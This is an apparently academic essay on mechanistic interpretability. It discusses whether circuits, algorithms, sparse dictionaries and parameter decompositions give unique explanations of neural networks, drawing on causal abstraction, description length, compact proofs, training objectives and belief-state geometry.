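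Fodor replied in 1997 that pain supports reliable generalisations and jade doesn't, and that we simply discover this. He admitted he couldn't say why such generalisations exist. Ned Block offered part of an answer the same year. He argued that the laws of nature allow only some ways of building a thing with a given function, so the realizers of that function have more in common than their materials suggest. McCracken and colleagues give an explanation of this kind for modular addition. They prove that if neurons follow cosine waves with randomly chosen frequencies, a number of frequencies proportional to log n is very likely to separate the right answer from all the wrong ones. The common law then follows from something the different circuits share, as in a good minimal model.

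Lawrence Shapiro argued in *Multiple Realizations* (2000) that two things count as different realizations only if they differ in ways that matter to how they do the job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design don't qualify, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull a cork. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, clocks and pizzas may be more like corkscrews of different metals than corkscrews of different designs, and the best-known example of multiple realization in small networks largely disappears. Elliott Sober (1999) thought that the choice between one broad explanation and several detailed ones depends on what we want to use them for. This seems right for modular addition, where the abstract template is better for comparing architectures and the pizza formula is better for predicting which pairs of numbers a network handles poorly.

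### One interchange intervention

All this assumes that researchers can tell which algorithm a network follows. The main method is causal abstraction, which compares interventions on a simple algorithm with matching interventions on the network.

Suppose a network takes four shapes as input, a left pair and a right pair. It should output yes if the shapes match within both pairs or within neither, and no otherwise. A proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. L records whether the left pair matches, and R records whether the right pair does. The output is yes if L and R agree.

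1. The first input is circle, circle, square, star. L is yes and R is no, so the answer is no.
2. The second input is circle, star, square, square. Here L is no.
3. The experimenter runs the first input again but sets L to its value from the second. L and R now agree, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes.

The experimenter runs the network on the second input, records the part of its activations that supposedly holds L, and then runs the network on the first input with that part overwritten by the recording. If the output changes from no to yes, the network has passed one test. Copying the same part from triangle, triangle, square, square should leave the answer at no, because L is yes there, as it is for the first input, and it shouldn't matter which shapes matched once L is fixed.

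A network's interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests that it passes. A high score is much better evidence than a correlation between L and some neuron. But the experimenter chooses which part of the activations to overwrite, and often trains a map to find it.

### Many explanations of one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether such tests single out one explanation. They used a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. For example, they can check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or they can check separately for each case in which one input is 1 and the other is 0.

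Starting from circuits, they found 85 parts of the network that each computed XOR perfectly alone, and each part had on average about 536 consistent readings as logic gates. Starting from algorithms, they tried two candidates and both fitted, with 159 places in the network where one or the other passed every interchange test. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) states formally that a network and an algorithm can agree exactly under interventions without that agreement showing where the network represents each variable.

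As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' output.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so many wrong explanations can pass every test. A richer task should rule out more of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations did fall, though only up to four gates. They don't claim that language models have this problem to the same degree, but they reasonably ask anyone who thinks it disappears with scale to show why.

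Some would accept either of two explanations if both predict the output and both help an engineer control it. This is sensible for many practical tasks, but it means giving up the claim that one of the two is the network's algorithm.

### When any algorithm fits any network

With a flexible enough map between network and algorithm, the test loses its content. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that any algorithm for a task then passes every interchange test on any network, given five assumptions:

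- The inputs can be listed one by one, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because a nonlinear map can carry out the whole algorithm itself. Each input produces a distinct set of activations in a layer, so the map can use them to look up whatever the algorithm would have computed from that input. It can then put these values in any coordinates the researcher chooses. When the researcher changes one of the values, the map only has to translate the result back into activations that make the network give the required answer. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

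In experiments that went beyond the theorem, Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm's intermediate variable was the order of the names. With a nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly matched even models with random weights, which can't do the task.

Putnam raised a similar problem in *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton if physical states can be paired freely with computational states. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation must also respond correctly in circumstances that never arise. Interchange interventions test such circumstances, but Sutter and colleagues show that passing these tests isn't enough to establish that a network implements an algorithm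 if the pairing remains free.

The obvious remedy is to restrict the map to rotations of the activations, which amounts to assuming that variables are directions. The theorem no longer applies under this restriction. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the match under such maps improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, as it should in a real test. The assumption is also reasonable for language models. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks do.

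*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can imitate the variable a researcher is looking for by connecting causally unrelated features. This happens with some linear maps that are more flexible than rotations. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations avoid some of these errors but fail on tasks where the representation is more complicated.

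A second restriction is that the map must work on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the match broke down. This restriction seems the more important one, because a map that has memorised the right answers shouldn't work on names it has never seen. Sutter and colleagues have no general rule for trading a map's accuracy against its complexity, and recommend deciding case by case. One could also prefer the algorithm and map that together have the shortest description.

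### Where a circuit ends

Circuits avoid part of this problem because they consist of the network's own components. But someone has to decide which components belong.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) contains a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1, two internal nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. On ordinary inputs, A alone, B alone, and both together each reproduce the output. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out because A and B tie. Interventions do distinguish the circuits. When the input is 0, forcing B to 1 makes the output 1, which a circuit containing only A fails to predict. Only the circuit with both nodes correctly predicts the result of every such intervention.

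In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked for the same ambiguity in language models. The study follows up a demonstration by Goodfire in which removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz tested three smaller models, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, on questions that take two steps to answer. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and overwrote their activity with values from a question about the first step alone. Overwriting these neurons made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while overwriting random neurons never did.

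Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test them all. The smallest subset that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the case. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. So the experiments identified neurons that matter, but usually not a single indispensable circuit. The effects carried over to rephrasings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions, which suggests that these groups are specific to particular facts more than to two-step reasoning in general.

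In another experiment, Yavuz set 12 neurons to zero while a model chose the capital of a country. This reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent on the original questions and by 24 per cent on new ones. But replacing the neurons' activity with values from questions about other countries had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every country. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed, and there was no sign that they carried information about a particular capital. Removing a circuit can therefore have a similar effect on new inputs even when the circuit doesn't explain why the model chose a particular answer.

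Some evidence suggests that algorithms are more stable than circuits. Earlier studies had found that Pythia models of different sizes use the same procedure, although the larger ones need more components to carry it out. Sun and Toneva compared models on sentences with two names, like the one about the mango. By their measure, models shared the procedure within the Pythia family and within GPT-2, with average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, but had little in common between the two families, at 0.13. The same description of the algorithm therefore applied to models of very different sizes, but not to both families.

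### Arithmetic in language models

Modular addition is an unusually favourable case for finding an algorithm, because the network learns only that task and regularisation during training removes most of what it memorised. Language models learn ordinary arithmetic along with many other things, and researchers who looked for an algorithm in them often found a collection of rules of thumb.

Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced the arithmetic of several language models to a small share of their neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern in the problem. One might be active when the answer falls within a certain range, and another when a number leaves a certain remainder after division. Each raises the scores of the answers that fit its pattern, and the correct answer scores highest because it fits the most patterns. Ameisen and colleagues found something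 similar when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the sum, another uses the final digits 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5, and together they give 95.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) describe much the same ability quite differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three language models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of several periods, including 10 and 100. They argue that the models add by a version of the clock algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues examined some of the same models.

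The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to one remainder modulo 10 responds to one arc of a circle with period 10, so many of these neurons together could carry out a rotation that none of them performs alone. One could also stretch the template of McCracken and colleagues to cover Claude's method, since the last digit and the rough size each rule out different wrong answers. But a template that covers more methods predicts less about each of them. To predict which sums a model will get wrong, one would probably need to know its rules of thumb and where they fail.

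## Choosing a level by description length

When several algorithms, circuits or dictionaries fit the same network, an obvious tie-breaker is to prefer the shortest. The minimum description length principle turns this preference into a calculation. If D is the data and M is a model of them, the best model minimises

L(D) = L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the number of bits needed to write down the model, and L(D | M) is the number needed to specify the data for someone who already has the model. Specifying an outcome takes −log₂ p bits if the model gives it probability p, so a model that predicts well keeps L(D | M) small. A very simple model makes L(D | M) large, while a very detailed one makes L(M) large.

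If this worked for networks, it could single out a privileged level, which closure cannot do.

### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) used compression to explain in what sense beliefs are real, even though nobody can point to one in a brain. He proposed that data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

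His example is a set of 900-dot images, all made from the same row of black and white squares with different amounts of noise. Listing every dot in an image takes 900 bits. If noise has flipped 1 per cent of the dots, a short rule for the squares plus about 73 bits of corrections describes the image. At 25 per cent the corrections take about 730 bits, and at 50 per cent they take 900, so the rule no longer shortens the description and the pattern is gone.

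Dennett accepted that the same data can contain several real patterns. One observer may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and Dennett thought there might be no further fact that made one of them right. His second requirement was projectability, which means that a pattern continues to hold in new cases. The philosopher James McAllister discusses this requirement in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026).

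### Neurons against dictionaries

Suppose we want to describe the activity of 1,000 neurons, and 8 bits per neuron gives the accuracy we need. Each activation (one snapshot of all the neurons) then takes 8,000 bits. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary with 16,000 entries might reach the same accuracy using 50 entries per activation. There are about 2⁴⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 entries from 16,000, so it takes about 484 bits to specify which are active and another 400 to give their strengths. The description must also include the dictionary itself, which takes 128 million bits if each of the 16,000 entries is a list of 1,000 8-bit numbers. The dictionary therefore saves bits overall only after about 18,000 activations.

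A smaller dictionary may do better for a while. Suppose one with 2,000 entries needs 100 active entries for the same accuracy.

| Description | Bits per activation | Bits for the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 8,000 | none |
| 2,000 entries, 100 active | 1,368 | 16 million |
| 16,000 entries, 50 active | 884 | 128 million |

For the same network, which description is shortest depends on the number of activations. The neurons give the shortest description of up to about 2,400 activations, the small dictionary does from there to about 231,000, and the large dictionary does beyond that.

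Which description is shortest also depends on the error allowed. Halving the error takes one more bit per neuron, or 9,000 bits in total. Sparse dictionaries often need many more entries to capture the last details. If the large dictionary needed 600 active entries, each activation would take about 9,085 bits, and no amount of data would make the dictionary worthwhile. If the allowed error is as large as the activity's variance, the best description is the average, which is the same for every input.

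### Judging sparse autoencoders by compression

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this reasoning to real dictionaries. They estimated the cost of one activation as at most

L₀ (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active entries, B is the number of bits for each strength and D is the size of the dictionary. For a GPT-2 autoencoder with 65 active entries out of 25,000, and 7 bits per strength, this gives 1,405 bits. The 768 raw numbers take 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. The paper gives 13,993 bits for this case, but that figure comes from multiplying the two terms in the brackets. Adding them, as the formula requires, gives about 2,006. The autoencoder still wins, by less.

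Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with the raw numbers is slightly unfair, because the autoencoder captures only 93 per cent of the variance, but the correction is more than slight. If the code for the raw numbers may also lose 7 per cent of the variance, an ideal one needs at most ½ log₂(1/0.07), or 1.92 bits, per number, which is about 1,470 bits in total. The autoencoder's description also shrinks, to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the active entries doesn't matter. At equal error, the sparse description is about a quarter shorter, rather than nearly three quarters shorter as in the original figures.

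Their main experiment did hold the error fixed. They trained autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same reconstruction error. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description had dictionary entries that looked like pen strokes. Narrower dictionaries had entries for small fragments, and wider ones had entries that resembled whole digits from the training set. Most people would choose strokes, so this result is encouraging, though handwritten digits are much simpler than a language model's activations.

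Description length is also a more sensible criterion than sparsity for feature splitting. Suppose two features are each active 10 per cent of the time. A dictionary can have one entry for each, or three entries that are never active together: the first feature alone, the second alone, and both. Three entries always reduce the average number active. But if the features are independent, they increase the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits. They save bits only when the features often occur together. For example, if both features are active together 8 per cent of the time, the description length falls to 0.685 bits.

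These figures are for a code that describes each entry separately, and a different code can change the result. Suppose 20 per cent of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. With separate coding, entries for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.938 bits, while entries for "animal" and "bird" take 1.191. But if the code describes "bird" only when "animal" is present, the second pair needs only 0.922 bits, fewer than the first. If the code can use every dependency between entries, both pairs take 0.922 bits, because they carry the same information.

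Under an ideal code, we therefore can't choose between these dictionaries by how many bits it takes to encode their activations. The preference comes from restricting the code. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend such a restriction by arguing that people need to understand features one at a time, without keeping track of thousands of interactions. That argument is reasonable, but it is based on human limitations rather than on properties of the network.

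### Splitting the weights

A dictionary compresses a network's activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed to compress the weights that perform the computation instead. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the network's weights as one long list θ and writes it as a sum

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

where each piece P_c is a list of the same length. Training pushes the pieces to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to be specialised enough that each input needs only a few of them. To find out which pieces an input needs, the method estimates each one's influence on the output, keeps the most influential, and trains those to reproduce the output without the rest.

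In a toy network that stored five features in two dimensions, the method found a separate piece for each feature. The pieces pointed in almost exactly the right direction (cosine similarity 0.998), but were about 11 per cent too short. In a second network, which computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, the method found a piece for each function. It also worked when the functions were spread over two layers, though less cleanly. A description by neurons or layers would not have shown this structure.

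The method took a lot of computation, because every piece was as large as the network, and it worked only within a narrow range of settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the large pieces with rank-one matrices. Each of these measures the activity along one direction and writes a proportional amount along another, so a piece of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix needs only 2,000 numbers instead of a million. For each input, a small trained function assigns each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. The new method then multiplies the piece by a random number between g and 1 and requires the network's output to stay the same. If g is 0, it must therefore be possible to remove the piece, wholly or partly, without changing the output. If g is 1, the piece is always kept whole. The new method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks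 and in two harder ones where the earlier method had failed.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended it to transformers and found pieces of GPT-2 Small that correspond to concepts such as golf and basketball. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes decompositions of models with up to 8 billion parameters, in which 32 pieces are active on average.

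*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed results. It splits a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 usable pieces. On average, 205 of them matter for any one token, and identifying those 205 takes about 1,440 bits. Removing the others raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The researchers also changed how the model predicts emoticons by editing a single piece by hand, which is some evidence that the pieces do what their descriptions suggest.

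Bushnaq and colleagues' main innovation is a harder test, in which they search for the combination of removals that does the most damage and train the pieces to withstand it. This matters because if one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a method that only removes them together would wrongly classify both as unimportant.

This test also rules out a short description that is only a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate piece for every training input, chosen to give the right output, plus one final piece to make the sum come out right. Each input would then need just one piece, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the pieces would have nothing to do with how the network works. This decomposition fails the test because pieces meant for other inputs interfere when they are left partly in place.

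The real decomposition only partly passes the test. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the output diverged from the original by 0.83 nats. After 320 steps it diverged by 40 nats, so removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces greatly changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, since the search can exploit random interference that almost never matters. They have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

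### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Another way to measure an explanation is by how much computation it saves in a proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One can prove such a network's exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. This takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

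The networks' attention to a number grows about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by one, so nearly all of it goes to the largest number, which the networks then copy to their output. A proof that examines attention, copying and the remaining direct path separately needs to consider only inputs with at most three different numbers. It guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.31 per cent with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than checking every input. A still shorter proof, with 2²¹ operations, guarantees only 70.2 per cent.

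The networks are equally accurate in all three cases. The guarantees get weaker because the shorter proofs must use worst-case bounds for whatever the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that the guarantees weaken less when the explanation is more faithful. This makes compact proofs a better test than compression alone, because a wrong explanation can be short but won't yield a strong guarantee.

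Worst-case error bounds become very loose in deep networks. If each layer could at most triple an error, ten layers could multiply it by 59,049, and a proof has to allow for this even if errors hardly grow in practice. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build a proof automatically from a dictionary that covers several layers, but its bounds for whole models are too weak to guarantee anything. Part of the error arises when several features feed the same neuron. Training the dictionary to avoid this helped. In one layer of a small story-writing model, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the dictionary's performance, compared with 10 per cent without that training.

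### Is there one shortest description?

The case for a privileged level would be strong if the same level gave the shortest description under every reasonable code, set of inputs and tolerated error. A theorem about Kolmogorov complexity seems to help with the choice of code. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces them, and switching to another general-purpose programming language changes it by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. If the translator is 10,000 bits long and one dictionary saves 484 bits per activation, the choice of language stops mattering after about 21 activations. Suñé and Martínez base a criterion for real patterns on a version of Kolmogorov complexity.

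However, no procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so researchers use restricted codes, which the theorem doesn't cover. Whether a code treats "animal" and "bird" as separate or nested changes the number of bits needed to encode every activation, so the difference in total length grows with more data.

The choice of inputs matters most for rare features. An entry of 1,000 numbers, at 8 bits each, takes 8,000 bits to store. If it saves 20 bits each time it is active, it must be active 400 times to offset its storage. A feature for planned deception that is active only 100 times in a sample of ordinary text would be left out, however important it was, but it would be kept if the sample were chosen to contain enough deception.

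It is hard to decide how much error to tolerate. Demanding an exact description, with a correction for every discrepancy, would avoid the choice, but the description would use many of its bits on small details of the activations that don't affect the output. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, let the user set the tolerance and then look for the simplest explanation that meets it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a decomposition that would add pieces as the user asked for more accuracy. Both proposals give a best description for each tolerance.

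A curve could still single out one level if it had a sharp bend. Suppose each extra bit reduces the error by one unit up to 900 bits, and by only a thousandth of a unit after that. Anyone whose limit is between 1 and 1,000 extra bits per unit of error removed would stop at 900. But if the error is proportional to 1/R, where R is the number of bits, the best R changes smoothly with that limit. Such a curve may look bent on a graph, but rescaling the axes moves the apparent bend.

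Some bends do seem to be real. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite experiments on synthetic data where description length was lowest when the dictionary had the correct number of features, and they found a similar minimum for handwritten digits. For the four-number task, the trade-off between the strength of a proof's guarantee and the number of operations it requires also bends. Weakening the guarantee by about 5 points cuts the operations by a factor of four million, but weakening it by another 25 points cuts them by only a factor of 16. The bend occurs at the proof that separates the network into attention, copying and the direct path, which is a natural way to describe the network.

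The best reply to the worries about codes and tolerances is therefore that a level deserves special standing if its bend stays in place under many reasonable choices of both. This is a good standard, but nobody has yet shown that any level in a language model meets it. The digit experiment used one error level and one kind of code, and a better proof might smooth out the bend in the four-number task. Bushnaq and colleagues counted complexity in three ways, and their pieces gave a better trade-off than transcoders each time. But this advantage disappeared when they trained the methods on matching objectives, and the comparison between methods did not test whether a bend stays in place.

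### Compression and understanding

Even a unique shortest description might not explain anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't generally help anyone understand it. They also distinguish explanations that only give the same outputs as a network from those whose intermediate steps match the network's own. The five-cosine formula for modular addition, for example, may match only the outputs.

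The description length should also include the length of the map that links a description to the network. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* summarises the work of the philosopher Tyler Millhouse, who thinks compressibility is not enough because it ignores how one interprets a system as showing the pattern. He would also require the interpreting program to be short. This would penalise the nonlinear maps that made language models with random weights appear to follow an algorithm, since such a map has to contain most of the algorithm.

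It is an open question whether people could understand the description that remained after all this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms networks use to generalise, and argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed otherwise. Gauderis and colleagues rely on the same conjecture when they argue that compressing a network's structure leads to simpler explanations for people. They accept that simplicity depends on the interpreter's goals, background knowledge and computing power. For example, a description that uses Fourier analysis may be short for a mathematician who knows the subject but long for an engineer who has to learn it first.

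## Explaining networks by their training objective

The code that trained a network is also a short description of it, and one that most engineers can read. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines can define a network that learns to recognise objects, whereas the trained network has millions of weights that nobody can follow. They propose to explain networks by their objective (the quantity that training improves), their architecture, and their learning rule (which adjusts the weights), so the learned weights count as detail. *A deep learning framework for neuroscience* (2019), which both wrote with Blake Richards and many colleagues, recommends studying brains in the same way.

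Lillicrap and Kording reject the comparison with a gas because atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each brain cell may be unique and may carry a memory from birth. Their main argument is about compression. Three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, despite its 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a short set of rules for playing Go well. Everyday knowledge is probably even harder to compress, because facts such as that balloons are often rubber and that clowns tend to hold them don't follow from any general principle. A network that performs as well as a person has to store a great many such facts, so any description that works equally well must be long.

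That seems right for a complete description, but a mechanism can be simple even if the information it stores is not. A phone book with a million random seven-digit numbers takes about 23 million bits to store and can't be compressed further, yet the procedure for looking up a number takes only a few lines. A network might likewise retrieve millions of unrelated facts by the same mechanism, in which case a theory of retrieval could be short and closed.

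The training code is also short only because it leaves out the data. The photographs used to train an object recogniser usually take up far more storage than its weights, so the code and data together would be a longer description than the weights. Lillicrap and Kording have a better reason for preferring the recipe, which is that an engineer who knows it can change it to build networks for other tasks.

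### Organs, birds and Marr's levels

Biologists explain organs similarly when they say the heart exists to pump blood. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, give the example of Clark's nutcrackers, birds that bury thousands of seeds and find them months later. Nutcrackers do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on buried food. A biologist could have predicted this difference from the birds' way of life without examining their neurons, but would still not know how either bird finds a seed.

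Explaining a network by its training objective resembles explanation at the computational level, the highest of David Marr's three levels. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) defines this level as a description of a system's goal as a mapping from inputs to outputs. For a cash register, the computational level is addition, the algorithmic level is a procedure for adding and carrying decimal digits, and the implementation level is the gears or electronics.

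Marr's computational level describes what a finished system does, which is not quite the same as what its training objective rewarded. McCoy and colleagues illustrate the difference with human back pain, which biologists attribute partly to a spine that evolved for walking on four legs. Similarly, language models learn to predict the next token, but people use them to translate or do arithmetic.

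Some researchers apply Marr's levels to the training process, treating the learning rule as the algorithm. Davies and Khakzar object that this leaves open what the trained network represents and which algorithm it follows.

### Why probable answers are easier

McCoy and colleagues used the objective to predict where language models would make mistakes. One of their tasks was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. By Bayes' rule, the best output for a given input maximises

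P(input | output) × P(output)

Only one output fits a cipher's input, so how common that output is should not matter. But a network's estimate of the fit is imperfect. If it estimates that the correct sentence fits 100 times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text, it will assign the wrong sentence ten times the probability of the correct one.

In 2023, GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13 per cent when it was an improbable one. When reversing a list of words, it scored 97 per cent for probable answers and 53 per cent for improbable ones. Its mistakes were often fluent, as when it decoded a sentence about something nobody had exactly planned as one about being unprepared for the apocalypse. McCoy and colleagues also predicted that rare tasks would be harder than equally complex common ones.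 GPT-4 correctly translated 42 per cent of sentences into ordinary Pig Latin, a children's word game, and 23 per cent into a rare variant.

These are good predictions, but they depend on more than the training objective. A perfect next-token predictor would decode a correctly enciphered message no matter how improbable the message was. The effect occurs only when the network is unsure of the cipher, and its size depends on how unsure the network is. McCoy and colleagues therefore claim only that some cases are harder than others, without predicting by how much. The pattern can also arise without training on next-token prediction, since a person reading smudged handwriting leans towards probable words too.

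The effect persisted in o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI trained to work through problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1's accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47 per cent for the least probable answers to 92 per cent for the most probable. The model also tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. The difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared, but some of it returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by having o1 sort words that all began with "i".

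Later results are more mixed. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tests models on sentences with nested clauses like the one in its title. On easy questions about the most complex sentences, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 48.9 points for implausible sentences and 13.7 for plausible ones, but Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences. Wang and Shi (2025), in *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance*, found that the logical form of an argument, as well as probability, helps to predict how well a model handles it.

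The largest recent contrast comes from programming. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in common and rare programming languages. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than about 11 per cent in any of five rare languages. These languages are also difficult by design (one has only eight commands), so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rarity.

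GPT-5.4 was among the models that did badly. But *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (2026) reports that as an agent that could write and test code freely, it solved 99.7 per cent of problems across four rare languages, while a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, solved 11.3 per cent. The study behind these figures, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), explains that the strongest agents write a program in a familiar language that generates the code in the rare one. This strategy makes sense given the training objective, because it moves the work into a language that is common in training text. But nobody could have derived either of GPT-5.4's scores from the objective.

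### Deriving a shape from the task

Researchers can also use the objective to predict something about a network's internals. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained transformers on text from hidden Markov processes. Such a process moves between hidden states with fixed probabilities and emits a token at each move, and an observer sees only the tokens.

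Their simplest example cycles through three states, here called Zero, One and Random. Zero always emits 0, One always emits 1, and Random emits either with equal chance before the cycle starts again. An ideal observer's belief state is the set of probabilities it assigns to the three states. After each token, the observer multiplies each state's probability by the chance that the state would emit that token, moves the result to the next state in the cycle, and rescales the three results to sum to 1.

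Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 1/3 for each state and sees a 1. Zero never emits a 1, One always does, and Random does half the time. The process is therefore twice as likely to have moved from One to Random as from Random to Zero. The rest of the table follows in the same way.

| Tokens so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next token is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
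|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The forecast for the next token is the same after "1, 0" and "0, 1", but the forecast for the token after that is very different. An observer who remembered only the next-token forecast would soon make avoidable mistakes. The belief state is the smallest summary of the past that keeps all the information the past holds about the future, which makes it closed in Rosas and colleagues' sense. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) notes that several fields, including reinforcement learning, arrived at the same idea independently.

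Three probabilities that add up to 1 define a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty. This process has only seven such points, but for a process called Mess3 the points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on Mess3 would contain the same fractal, and they found it using a linear map from the 64 numbers in the final residual stream to the belief states. When they paired activations with the wrong beliefs, the map sent every point to the middle of the triangle.

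For Mess3, the next-token probabilities contain the same information as the beliefs, so this result doesn't show that the network keeps anything more than those probabilities. Results from a second process, which emits two random bits and then their XOR, do show that it keeps more. Many of this process's 36 belief states give the same next-token forecast, yet distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs closely (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and distances between next-token forecasts poorly (0.31). Shai and colleagues found this geometry only when they combined the activations of all layers.

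Few theories of network internals have predicted anything so specific in advance. Still, optimal prediction determines only which information a network needs. A network could store the beliefs in a nonlinear form and predict just as well, so the linear map was an additional guess that turned out to be right.

Architecture also affects the geometry. The exact rule updates beliefs one token at a time, while attention combines all the earlier tokens in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how attention carries out a restricted version of the rule, which gives the geometry distinctive features.

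### From toy processes to language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models. Each prompt contained 20,000 tokens, written as letters, from one of 40 hidden Markov processes that the models had never trained on. A linear map from the activations at the best layer recovered the beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When the researchers overwrote the part of the activations that the map used with the appropriate belief, the models still predicted well. Overwriting it with an unrelated belief made their predictions much worse.

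The researchers chose processes that the models could predict nearly optimally, so the result may not hold for harder ones. Even on the chosen processes, the main model's output was typically only about as accurate as that of a simple predictor that uses the last three to five tokens. Some of the information the linear map recovered apparently never reached the output.

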